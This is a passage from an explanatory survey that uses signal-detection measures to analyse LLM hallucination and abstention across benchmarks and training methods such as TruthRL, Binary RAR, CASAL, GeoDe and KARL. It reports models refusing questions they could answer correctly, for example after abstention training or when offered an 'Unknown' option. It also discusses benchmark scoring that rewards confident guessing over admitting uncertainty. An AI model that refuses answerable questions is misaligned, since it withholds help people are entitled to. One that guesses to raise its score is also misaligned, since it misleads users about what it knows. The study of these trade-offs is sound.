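The original study found z-ROC slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, ranging from 0.52 to 0.84. Cacioli suggests that the evidence varies more for right answers because models have learned some facts very well and others only barely, while their wrong answers cluster at intermediate probabilities.

The slopes were less certain than they appeared. Cacioli also estimated the ratio of the two spreads by fitting bell curves to the data, and if the evidence really followed bell curves, the two estimates would agree. These are the TriviaQA results at a temperature of 1.0:

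| Model | Slope, original study | Ratio from fitted curves, original study | Slope, follow-up with old scoring | Slope, follow-up with corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.78 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

For the two Llama models, the follow-up's slopes match the original study's fitted ratios, not its slopes. The base model's wrong answers therefore seem to vary more than its right ones, the opposite of the original conclusion. Changing the scoring had much less effect than changing the bins. Both instruction-trained models still have lower slopes than the base model, so that difference is more trustworthy than the original numbers.

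### Right answers marked wrong

An automatic scorer marked answers right or wrong by comparing them with lists of accepted answers. People checked 1,200 of its decisions and found a missed-match rate (correct answers marked wrong) of 30.1%. Incomplete lists caused 57% of the misses and wordy replies caused 32%. Wrong answers marked right were rare, at 1.3%.

The follow-up shows that the scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it rejected the right name inside a longer sentence and some models write longer sentences than others. Cacioli was therefore wrong to argue that the misses lowered measured discrimination uniformly and so left comparisons between models intact.

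Accepting any reply that contained a listed answer raised Mistral's accuracy from 42.7% to 56.0% but lowered its AUC from 0.855 to 0.792, moving it from first to last among the three original models. Wordy answers probably had lower average log-probabilities, so marking them wrong had made Mistral's confidence look better at predicting errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites earlier work by Santilli and colleagues, who found that AUC is systematically distorted when the confidence measure and the scoring both depend on answer length.

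When people checked another 630 replies, they found that 18.4% of those the new scorer had rejected were correct, and this error rate still differed between models by a factor of 2.4. Small differences in AUC between these models therefore mean little.

One result of the follow-up became stronger after the correction. It added a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and calculated each model's accuracy if it answered only the half of the questions with the highest log-probabilities:

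| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on the more confident half | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 74.0% | 0.847 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 82.8% | 0.833 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 80.1% | 0.760 |

Gemma is the most accurate when the models answer every question, but it gains the least from withholding answers, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct overtakes it once both withhold half. The evaluator imposed the cut-off for withholding, so these accuracies don't show whether the models would decline the same questions themselves.

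### Two models with the same share of aligned responses

When models can choose which questions to decline, published results usually don't include how they would score if they had to answer every question. *KGHaluBench* (2026), by Robertson, Liang and colleagues, shows how much this matters. The benchmark selects random people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database, and prompts models for a short overview of each with three specific facts. It first checks whether the response describes the right entity. Each model answered ten sets of 150 questions.

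| Model | Aligned with the entity | Hallucinated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.80% | 30.00% | 31.20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.80% | 58.67% | 2.53% |

Robertson and colleagues take the equal alignment rates to mean that the two models have equally broad knowledge. If so, Llama discriminates well, since it declined hundreds of questions without losing any aligned responses relative to Gemma. But Llama may have known some of the entities it declined to describe. Gemma declined so little that it must know between 39% and 41% of the entities, whereas Llama could know anything from 39% to 70%. Llama's discrimination depends on the true figure:

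| Share of entities Llama knows | H | FA | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 56% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.0 |

If Llama knew 56% of the entities, its refusals would be unrelated to its knowledge. Having it attempt the questions it declined would show which row is closest to the truth. The labels are also imperfect, because the check for the right entity matched human judgments only 79% of the time. For both models, even aligned responses got about half of the requested facts wrong.

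Llama's headline score is 28.9% and Gemma's is 19.5%, but the benchmark gives one point out of three for declining to answer. Based on the published rates, this credit accounts for about 10 points of Llama's score and 1 point of Gemma's, so the two models score almost the same on correct facts alone.

### Right, wrong and declined answers from current models

The AA-Omniscience benchmark provides enough information to calculate all three shares for current models. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and explains that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For instance, "25" is partially correct if the reference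 answer is 24.8.

The benchmark's hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This resembles a false-alarm rate, but the denominator includes questions that the model knew but declined. In the 1,000-question example, the hallucination rate would be 180/680, or 26%, compared with a true false-alarm rate of 30%. If the model then declined another 80 questions that it knew, its hallucination rate would fall to 24%, even though it gave fewer right answers and the same number of wrong ones.

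The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the wrong answers can be recovered from published figures. On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 a net score of 46. Since its accuracy is 68%, it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Solving the two formulas together gives its shares:

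| Model | Right | Wrong | Partially right or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |

Carbon gives fewer right answers than Fable and far fewer wrong ones. If both models could correctly answer 70% of the questions, and partial answers counted as declined, Fable's d' would be about 1.3 and Carbon's about 2.0. Carbon would be more cautious and also better at separating the questions it can answer from those it can't. But Fable declines so rarely that its d' depends heavily on the assumed percentage, falling from 1.6 at 69% to 0.8 at 72%. Carbon's d' would fall to about 1.3 if it could correctly answer 81% of the questions and was declining more than a quarter of those. The figures favour Carbon on discrimination but don't establish that it is better.

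The same question arises with two older Gemini models. On the original version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis reported accuracies of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with net scores of 16 and 33. Wrong answers therefore fell from 40% to 22%, while accuracy fell by only one point. The newer model may be better at discriminating between its right and wrong answers, or it may only have a higher threshold for answering. The older model gave a full answer to about 96% of the questions, so its results reveal little about whether it could have identified its own errors. Running both models again on the same questions, with abstention forbidden and their answer probabilities recorded, would separate these explanations.

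## Testing whether abstention training improves discrimination

Abstention training teaches a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. Afterwards the model usually gives fewer wrong answers, and a larger share of its attempts are right, but a stricter threshold for answering would also have both effects. To test whether training improved discrimination, an evaluator can compare the trained model with the original at the same answer rate, letting the original decline whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off. In the most direct comparison, on open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best training method was no better than a good confidence cut-off at selecting which questions to decline.

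### Matching the answer rate

The test needs one set of questions and both versions of the model:

1. Make the original model answer every question. Record whether each answer is right and how confident the model is in it.
2. Let the trained model answer or decline the same questions, and note its answer rate.
3. Find the cut-off at which the original would answer the same share of questions. This step doesn't use the correct answers, so it can't give the original an unfair advantage.
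4. Compare the share of attempts that are wrong.
5. Make the trained model answer every question too, and compare its forced-answer accuracy with the original's.
6. Sort the questions into known and unknown by the original's forced answers. Calculate H and FA for both versions with these same classes, and bootstrap over the questions to get confidence intervals.

Step 5 matters because training can change a model's answers as well as whether it gives them, and extra knowledge lowers errors at any answer rate.

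### Risk-coverage curves and ROC curves

Researchers who study abstention usually plot the share of attempts that are wrong, called risk, against the answer rate, called coverage. Moving the cut-off from strict to lax traces a risk-coverage curve for the original model. An abstention-trained model answers or abstains without a cut-off, so it appears as a single point. Training has helped if that point lies below the curve.

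*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a curve is necessary. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first hallucinates far less and the second has far higher accuracy across all questions, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about.

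A risk-coverage curve contains the same information as an ROC curve, plus the model's knowledge. If K is the share of questions the model gets right when forced to answer, then

answer rate = K × H + (1 − K) × FA

risk = (1 − K) × FA / answer rate

The invented model knows 400 of 1,000 answers and has an H of 0.80 and an FA of 0.30, so it answers half the questions and gets 36% of its attempts wrong. If training teaches it 200 more answers but leaves d' at 1.37, and it still answers half the questions, its H falls to 0.70, its FA falls to 0.20, and 16% of its attempts are wrong. Its risk has more than halved at the same answer rate without any gain in discrimination.

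The area under the risk-coverage curve has the same problem. It averages risk over all answer rates, so lower is better, and it equals the forced-answer error rate if confidence is uninformative. When Zhang and colleagues trained models only to answer more accurately, this area shrank in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence measure. In many of those 28, the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell.

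### Three training methods against a cut-off

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three abstention methods:

- R-Tuning fine-tunes the model to follow each answer with a statement that it is sure or unsure, and an unsure answer counts as declined.
- TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.
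- UCPO also uses reinforcement learning but adjusts the value of declining as training proceeds.

The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people, places and works. For the cut-off, the researchers tried several measures of confidence. Semantic entropy, one of the best, has the model answer each question ten more times, groups those answers by meaning, and treats the model as confident if most agree. Another good measure was a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right.

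They also built a two-step alternative, TAPS, which trains the model to answer accurately, with no reward for declining, and then applies a cut-off. The table gives the share of attempts that were wrong, averaged over all nine combinations of model and question set. Within each row, every column has the same answer rates.

| Method | Trained model | Original, semantic entropy | Original, probe | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
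|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |

On average, R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than the original model with only a threshold applied. TruthRL did better than the original model by more than four points.

On average, TAPS with a probe matched or slightly beat TruthRL, but the results varied by model. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for declining, TAPS's risk was 5.1 points lower than TruthRL's on Qwen3-8B and 0.3 points higher on the other two models.

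A cut-off is also easier to adjust. With rewards of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, a model should in theory answer when its chance of being right exceeds 25% if declining earns −0.5, and 75% if it earns +0.5. But TruthRL's answer rate varied by less than five points over this range in eight of the nine combinations. In a separate test on Qwen2.5, the answer rate dropped sharply when the reward for declining rose from −1 to −0.9, and further increases had little consistent effect.

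### How TruthRL gained its advantage

At a fixed answer rate, a trained model can have lower risk than the original for two reasons. It may give better answers, or it may decline more of the questions that the original would have got wrong. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula:

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here c is the answer rate and r₀ is the original model's forced-answer error rate. G_ans is the number of answers that changed from wrong to right minus the number that changed from right to wrong, all divided by the number of attempts. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

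On average, the original model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong. When the original model abstained using a semantic-entropy cut-off, the figure was 84.6%, and the cut-off did better than TruthRL in six of the nine combinations. TruthRL's G_ans was positive in all nine and averaged 5.1 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that abstention training differs from a cut-off in how the model answers, not in how it abstains.

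Their figures for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where the answer rate was 72.7%, can be converted to hits and false alarms. In every row, a question counts as known if the original model answered it correctly when forced to answer, and as unknown otherwise.

| Who decides to decline | H | FA | d' | Attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, answer probability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 38.3% |
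| Original, asked if its answer is true | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.3 | 26.4% |
| Original, semantic entropy | 0.94 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 22.1% |
| TruthRL | 0.94 | 0.41 | 1.8 | 16.2% |

TruthRL and the semantic-entropy cut-off have almost the same operating point. The six-point difference in risk comes from TruthRL's better answers.

The first row shows how a weak baseline could have reversed the conclusion. If the researchers had measured confidence only by the average log-probability of the answer, TruthRL would have seemed to raise d' from 0.1 to 1.8. Answer probability was much more informative in Cacioli's experiments. It probably failed here because the models reasoned before answering, and after that reasoning even a wrong answer may be a highly probable continuation.

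TruthRL still has a practical advantage over semantic entropy because it needs only one answer per question instead of eleven. Training may therefore be a way to act on evidence the model already had with little computation. There is also weak evidence that training can do more than this. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B so that it declined additional questions, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low answer rates on Natural Questions and PopQA. The two performed about equally on TriviaQA.

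### Binary RAR and Qwen3-8B

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai et al., 2025) reports one of the larger reductions in wrong answers. Its method, Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), retrieves web documents related to the model's response and uses a second model to check whether they contradict it. The response earns a reward of 1 if no contradictions are found and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a right answer. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model discourages the trained model from declining every question.

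After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of PopQA questions, and accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Together with the published error rates, these figures give all three shares:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| Trained | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |

A first estimate treats the original model as if it had answered every question and assumes that training did not change what it knew. Under these assumptions, the model knew 22.3% of the answers, so H is 18.0/22.3, or 0.81, FA is 26.8/77.7, or 0.34, and d' is about 1.3.

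But the original model had already declined about 8% of the questions, so 22.3% overstates its knowledge. When Chen and colleagues made both versions answer every question, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so the model's knowledge hardly changed. With 20.6% as the base, H is 0.87, FA is still 0.34 and d' is about 1.6. All the PopQA percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a sample of 500 questions and a margin of error of about ±0.3 on d'.

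After abstention training, the model attempted half as many questions but lost only about an eighth of its right answers. Random abstention would have lost it half of them, so the trained model clearly discriminates, but this doesn't show that training improved its discrimination. We can't tell from the original model's refusals either, because it declined so few questions it knew that its hit rate was at the ceiling, and its d' could be anything from below 1 to about 2.

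A cut-off on the original model's confidence would be a better baseline, and Zhang and colleagues tested one on the same model with PopQA questions. With a cut-off based on semantic entropy, the original Qwen3-8B answered 41.2% of the questions and got 51.6% of its attempts wrong. The Binary RAR model answered 44.8% and got 59.8% of its attempts wrong. Even if the original had answered enough extra questions to reach 44.8% and got every extra one wrong, only 55.5% of its attempts would have been wrong. The original with the cut-off had an H of 0.89 and an FA of 0.27, for a d' of about 1.8.

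The two studies used different prompts, graders and samples of questions, and the original model's forced-answer accuracy was about two points higher in Zhang and colleagues' test. The comparison is therefore rough, but it provides no evidence that Binary RAR improved discrimination beyond what the original model's confidence already allowed.

The results for longer texts are more striking. When the models wrote short biographies, training cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6 but the number of correct claims only from 8.8 to 8.6, so it removed about three quarters of the false claims. To learn whether this selectivity is new, an evaluator could delete the least confident claims from the original model's biographies, as in the filtering baseline for captions, and compare the results.

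### Methods that aim for a sharper boundary

Researchers claim that several methods make a model better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Testing that claim requires counting both refusals on questions the model can answer correctly and errors on questions it can't.

To train a model with CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning), Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) first ask the original model each question ten times. They label a question known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. They then average the model's activations at one layer for each group, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction. They retrain part of that layer to push the activations for known and unknown questions further apart along this direction.

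*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduces GeoDe, which also starts from the original model's activations. GeoDe trains a linear probe to separate known from unknown questions, keeps the quarter of the training examples furthest from the probe's dividing line, and fine-tunes the model to answer the known questions and decline the unknown ones. This is meant to leave out ambiguous examples, such as lucky guesses, that would teach the model contradictory lessons.

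The table shows each method's results before and after training. For GeoDe, "before" is the original model prompted to decline when unsure. An and colleagues report F1 scores, so the GeoDe rates are estimates that assume neither the original nor the trained model ever answers a known question wrongly.

| Method | Questions | Refusals on known | Errors on unknown | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASAL | TriviaQA | 7.9% → 11.7% | 50.7% → 32.4% | 1.4 → 1.6 |
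| CASAL | PopQA | 18.2% → 19.1% | 74.4% → 23.4% | 0.3 → 1.6 |
| GeoDe, Llama3-8B | TriviaQA | 10% → 28% | 75% → 10% | 0.6 → 1.8 |
| GeoDe, Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 14% → 28% | 55% → 15% | 0.9 → 1.6 |

These are real improvements in the models' behaviour. On PopQA, for example, the original model's refusals were almost unrelated to what it knew, and after CASAL the two were related. But both methods take their training signal from the original model's activations, so those activations already contained at least some of the information needed to refuse well, even when the model refused poorly.

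CASAL has an advantage over other kinds of training on TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and two common preference and reinforcement learning methods. All three cut errors on unknown questions to between 33% and 35%, but raised refusals on known questions to between 15% and 18%. Their d' stayed between 1.3 and 1.4, no higher than the original model's, so they mainly made the threshold for answering stricter. On PopQA, CASAL and the other three methods all reached a d' of 1.5 to 1.6.

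Counting only refusals understates the harm from CASAL, because the model also became less accurate on the known questions it attempted. On TriviaQA, that accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.1%. The share of known questions it answered correctly therefore fell from about 88% to 80%, and the share it answered incorrectly rose from 4% to 9%. The test also leaves out questions that the original model answered correctly four to six times in ten, which makes it easier for every method.

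One of CASAL's best results looks doubtful. After training on TriviaQA, the model's error rate on unknown questions from another dataset, EntityQA, reportedly fell from 50.7% to 11.7%. But the original model's error rate and accuracy on EntityQA match its TriviaQA figures to two decimal places, and another table in the paper gives a different accuracy for EntityQA. The 50.7% figure may therefore be a copying error.

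Yang and colleagues also applied CASAL to a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using questions about pictures of food. Errors on unknown questions fell from 72% to 33%, while refusals of known ones rose from 14% to 25%. By the usual formulas, d' rose from 0.5 to 1.1 and c went from −0.8 to −0.1. The model therefore became more discriminating in its refusals and much more cautious.

GeoDe's advantage over R-Tuning depends on the model. On Llama3-8B, R-Tuning refused about 34% of known questions and gave wrong answers to 8% of unknown ones, while GeoDe refused 28% and gave wrong answers to 10%. The two methods therefore have almost the same d', but GeoDe has a laxer threshold for answering. On Qwen3-8B, they refused about equally many known questions, but GeoDe gave wrong answers to 15% of unknown ones, compared with 21% for R-Tuning. GeoDe therefore discriminates better than R-Tuning on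 Qwen3-8B, but not necessarily better than the original model, since Zhang and colleagues found that a plain cut-off also beat R-Tuning.

In An and colleagues' experiments, training easily moved the threshold for answering. They fixed the number of training examples at 20,000 and varied the share whose target was an answer instead of "I don't know". As this share rose, both accuracy and hallucination rose.

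### KARL's missing knowledge figure

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that updates its estimate of what the model knows as training proceeds. The model answers each training question several times. Declining earns −1 if any of those answers is right, because the question then counts as solvable, and +1 if none is. A first stage mixes in a reward for accuracy alone, because fixed rewards like TruthRL's sometimes led models to decline everything before they had learned to answer better.

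Gao and colleagues tested KARL on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to decline if unsure | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Accuracy only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |

KARL gave more right answers than the prompted original and far fewer wrong ones. But the number of known questions it refused can't be calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers alone. If the trained model could get 45% of the questions right if forced to answer them all, it refused 5% of the known ones and gave wrong answers to 30% of the unknown ones, and d' is about 2.1. If it could get 56% right, like the model trained for accuracy alone, it refused 24% of the known ones and gave wrong answers to 38% of the unknown ones, and d' is about 1.0.

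The second stage is meant to turn persistent errors into refusals without reducing accuracy. Without it, the model answered 50.6% of the questions correctly and 31.4% incorrectly. With it, the share of questions the model declined rose by 22.6 percentage points, and the share it answered correctly fell by 7.9 points. About a third of the extra refusals therefore replaced correct answers.

KARL answered 59.4% of questions and got 28.1% of those answers wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same base model with accuracy training and a probe answered 57.2% and got 28.3% of those wrong. The graders and prompts differed, but KARL doesn't appear to do much better than this simpler combination.

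### Adding an "Unknown" option

A model can also start declining to answer without further training. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) logic questions whose premises were sufficient to show whether the conclusion was true or false. When the prompt offered "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 points, from 79% to 59%. On multiple-choice questions with four options, adding "Unknown" had little effect.

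Replacing the abstention option "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by only 6.2 points at most. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

When Ling and colleagues removed the option to decline and asked the declined questions again, the models got about 66% right. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could answer but declined anyway. But guessing gets 50% right on true/false questions. A model that could answer a third of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 67%, so most of the refusals may have been justified.

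The refusals also weren't random. If the new option changed answers only by turning them into refusals, the models declined 25% of the questions they had got right and 71% of those they had got wrong. That corresponds to an H of 0.75, an FA of 0.29 and a d' of about 1.2. The option mainly gave the models a way to express doubt, and they used it with moderate discrimination but lost many right answers.

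Evaluators of abstention training should give the original and trained models the same opportunity to decline to answer. If only the trained model's prompt mentions "I don't know", part of the apparent effect of training may come from the prompt.

### Do models have the information to catch their errors?

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that training can't fully solve the problem, because models often lack the information to tell their wrong answers from their right ones. They think models have become more factual mostly by learning more facts, and much less by becoming aware of what they don't know.

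Yona and colleagues first distinguish calibration from discrimination. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a model could avoid hallucinating. They find that published AUCs for discrimination on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

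They then simulate how many right answers a model with such AUC values must withhold to reduce its errors from 25% of answers to 5%. With an AUC of 0.71, the model must withhold 52% of its right answers, and with 0.85 it must withhold about 28%. The share withheld falls below 5% only when the AUC reaches about 0.95.

The formulas for equal bell curves give nearly the same results if the target is errors on 5% of all questions, which means an FA of 0.20. An AUC of 0.71 corresponds to a d' of 0.78, which gives an H of 0.48. But users see only the answers a model gives, so a developer may want errors to make up 5% of attempts instead. Under the same assumptions, meeting that stricter target would mean withholding 94% of the right answers at an AUC of 0.71 and 46% at 0.85.

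Yona and colleagues support their view with several other findings:

- Probes trained to detect truth in a model's activations often fail on new kinds of questions.
- Models make some factual errors with high internal confidence.
- Training models to confess works for deliberate violations of safety rules but doesn't carry over to hallucinations.
- On a test called SimpleQA Verified, models that are right in most of their attempts also decline many questions, and no model combines high accuracy with few errors.

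As an alternative to declining to answer, they suggest that models express a level of certainty that matches their internal confidence. This requires a model to report its own state, but not to have the correct answer.

They acknowledge the opposing view that models do represent the truth internally and better probes could extract it. The evidence supports a limited version of this view. The PopQA results for CASAL show that models often don't use all the information they have when refusing. Zhang and colleagues' four measures of confidence also differed greatly on identical answers, so a low AUC may only reflect a poor choice of measure. Semantic entropy reached a d' of 1.8 for Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.90 if the spreads are equal. That is above the range in Yona and colleagues' review.

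Ling and colleagues found a similar pattern inside the open model Olmo-3-7B, where the middle layers still favoured the correct answer when the later layers switched to "Unknown". The commercial models' written reasoning is less encouraging. An automatic classifier judged that it had reached the right conclusion in 41% of the declined cases and a wrong one in 37%.

There is less support for the stronger claim that activations contain a lot of information missing from the answers. For the original models in Zhang and colleagues' study, the probe did no better than semantic entropy, which uses only the text of repeated answers. The probe did have an advantage after accuracy training, which made Llama's outward signs of confidence less informative, while a probe refitted to the new activations performed almost as well as before. An and colleagues found that their probe's AUC fell below 0.6,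 close to guessing, on the ambiguous questions nearest its dividing line. A linear probe may miss information that a more complex one would find.

All these probe results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they can't establish a limit for larger ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be an exception to Yona and colleagues' claim that progress has come mainly from knowledge, although its lower error rate may only reflect a stricter threshold for answering.

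## Setting the criterion and comparing it across tests

Changing a model's threshold doesn't improve its discrimination, but it may still be the right fix. A model that can distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, but guesses on the latter anyway, needs a higher threshold. How much higher depends on how serious mistakes are and how often answering is the right choice. The best criterion for one test or use may therefore be poor for another, and values of c from different tests don't measure caution on a common scale.

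### A cut-off based on the cost of a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × k

This is above zero, so that answering beats declining, when

p > k / (1 + k)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence cut-off is zero and the model should answer everything. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the cut-off is 50%. It rises to 75% when the penalty is three times the reward (k = 3) and to 90% when it is nine times the reward (k = 9).

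The invented text model that knows 400 of 1,000 answers and has a d' of 1.37 shows what the rule does to a score:

| Criterion | Right | Wrong | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 400 | 600 | 400 | −200 | −1,400 |
| −0.16 | 320 | 180 | 320 | 140 | −220 |
| +0.30 | 260 | 98 | 260 | 162 | −34 |
| +1.10 | 135 | 22 | 135 | 113 | 69 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

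The best criterion changes with the penalty k, although the model's knowledge and discrimination are the same in every row. When k is 3, the best c is +1.10, which means the model answers only when its confidence is at least 75%. Because 75% is the minimum, the share of its attempts that are right is higher, at 86%.

The rule assumes the model's confidence is calibrated. If it isn't, the developer can try different cut-offs on labelled questions, pick the one with the highest score and check it on other questions.

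### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is the k = 0 column in the table, where the best strategy is to answer everything. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because developers optimise models to do well on such tests, and guessing when uncertain raises the score.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes changing how the leading benchmarks score answers, because adding more hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place everywhere else. Each question would state a confidence target t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, so a target of 75% means a penalty of 3. When the penalty is k, a model maximizes its expected score by answering only if its chance of being correct exceeds k/(1 + k), and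 setting k to t/(1 − t) makes this cut-off equal to t. Because the target is stated, the model can also see which trade-off the evaluator wants between wrong answers and abstentions. The net score of AA-Omniscience corresponds to k = 1, a cut-off of 50%.

The proposal by Kalai and colleagues concerns the threshold. They argue that hallucinations first arise because a model can't distinguish some false statements from facts. New scoring rules don't supply the missing information. Training on such scores also might not move the threshold as intended. When Zhang and colleagues varied the reward for declining in TruthRL, the answer rate hardly changed in most of their tests.

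*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested stated thresholds on Gemma 27B, an open model. The study first measured the model's confidence in its answers and then allowed it to abstain. Without any stated threshold, Gemma was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 38.6%. Under the cost rule, 38.6% is the right threshold if a wrong answer loses about 0.63 points.

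When the prompt stated a threshold, Gemma abstained more often as the threshold rose. But it gave its own confidence too little weight. One extra point of confidence offset only 0.66 points of threshold, so if the threshold rose by 20 points, Gemma's confidence had to rise by about 30 for it to remain equally likely to answer. Gemma therefore followed the instruction, but more cautiously than the instruction required. This result covers only one model and doesn't show whether training on Kalai and colleagues' scoring would work better.

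### How base rates change the best criterion

The confidence cut-off depends only on costs, but the best c also depends on how many of the questions the model knows. Let K be that share. The odds that an answer is right are K/(1 − K) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the observed strength of evidence is on signal trials than on noise trials. Answering is therefore worthwhile when

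likelihood ratio > k × (1 − K) / K

With bell curves of equal spread, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d' times the distance from the midpoint, so the best criterion is

c = ln(k × (1 − K) / K) / d'

In the example with k = 3, the right-hand side of the inequality is 3 × 0.6/0.4, or 4.5. Its logarithm is 1.50, and dividing by 1.37 gives the c of +1.10.

If the model is given easier questions, 700 of which it knows, and d' is unchanged, the best c drops to +0.18, although the confidence cut-off is still 75%. Keeping c at +1.10 would give a score of 204 instead of 310, because the model would decline hundreds of questions it knew.

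If the spreads are unequal, the formula for c no longer applies, but the developer can still choose a threshold by lowering it as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms brings at least 4.5 points of hits. The best operating point is where the slope of the ROC curve equals 4.5.

For questions about objects in images, misses carry a penalty too, so k becomes the penalty for a false alarm divided by the penalty for a miss. K is the share of questions about objects that are present, which is half in POPE. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 real questions concern present objects and that misses and false alarms carry the same penalty. The invented models A and B make equally many mistakes on a balanced test, but here A would make 120 and B 280. A model that always answered "no" would make only 100. The formula gives a best c of +1.22 for both A and B, at which each would make fewer than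 80 mistakes.

If the Yes-No margins are calibrated log-odds for a balanced test, subtracting ln 9 (about 2.2) from every margin makes this adjustment. This is the same operation as the constant-shift control, but here it is used as a correction.

### Telling a model the base rate

Stating the base rate in the prompt moves the criterion in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Laubrock tested this with six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written, and the models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI.

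Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of "AI" by 16, so an ideal observer's log-odds would rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models' log-odds shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, the shift was 3.67 to 10.93 in five of the six models, partly because their log-odds were more extreme in general. Wording also affected the shift, which for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B was 10.65 when the AI share came first in the sentence and 5.61 when the human share did.

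The same experiment tests how independent c and d' are, since a stated base rate adds no evidence about any particular text. Across 72 comparisons, c changed by 1.19 on average and d' by 0.14. In 24 of them, c couldn't change because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever base rate was stated. Without those 24 comparisons, the average change in c was about 1.8.

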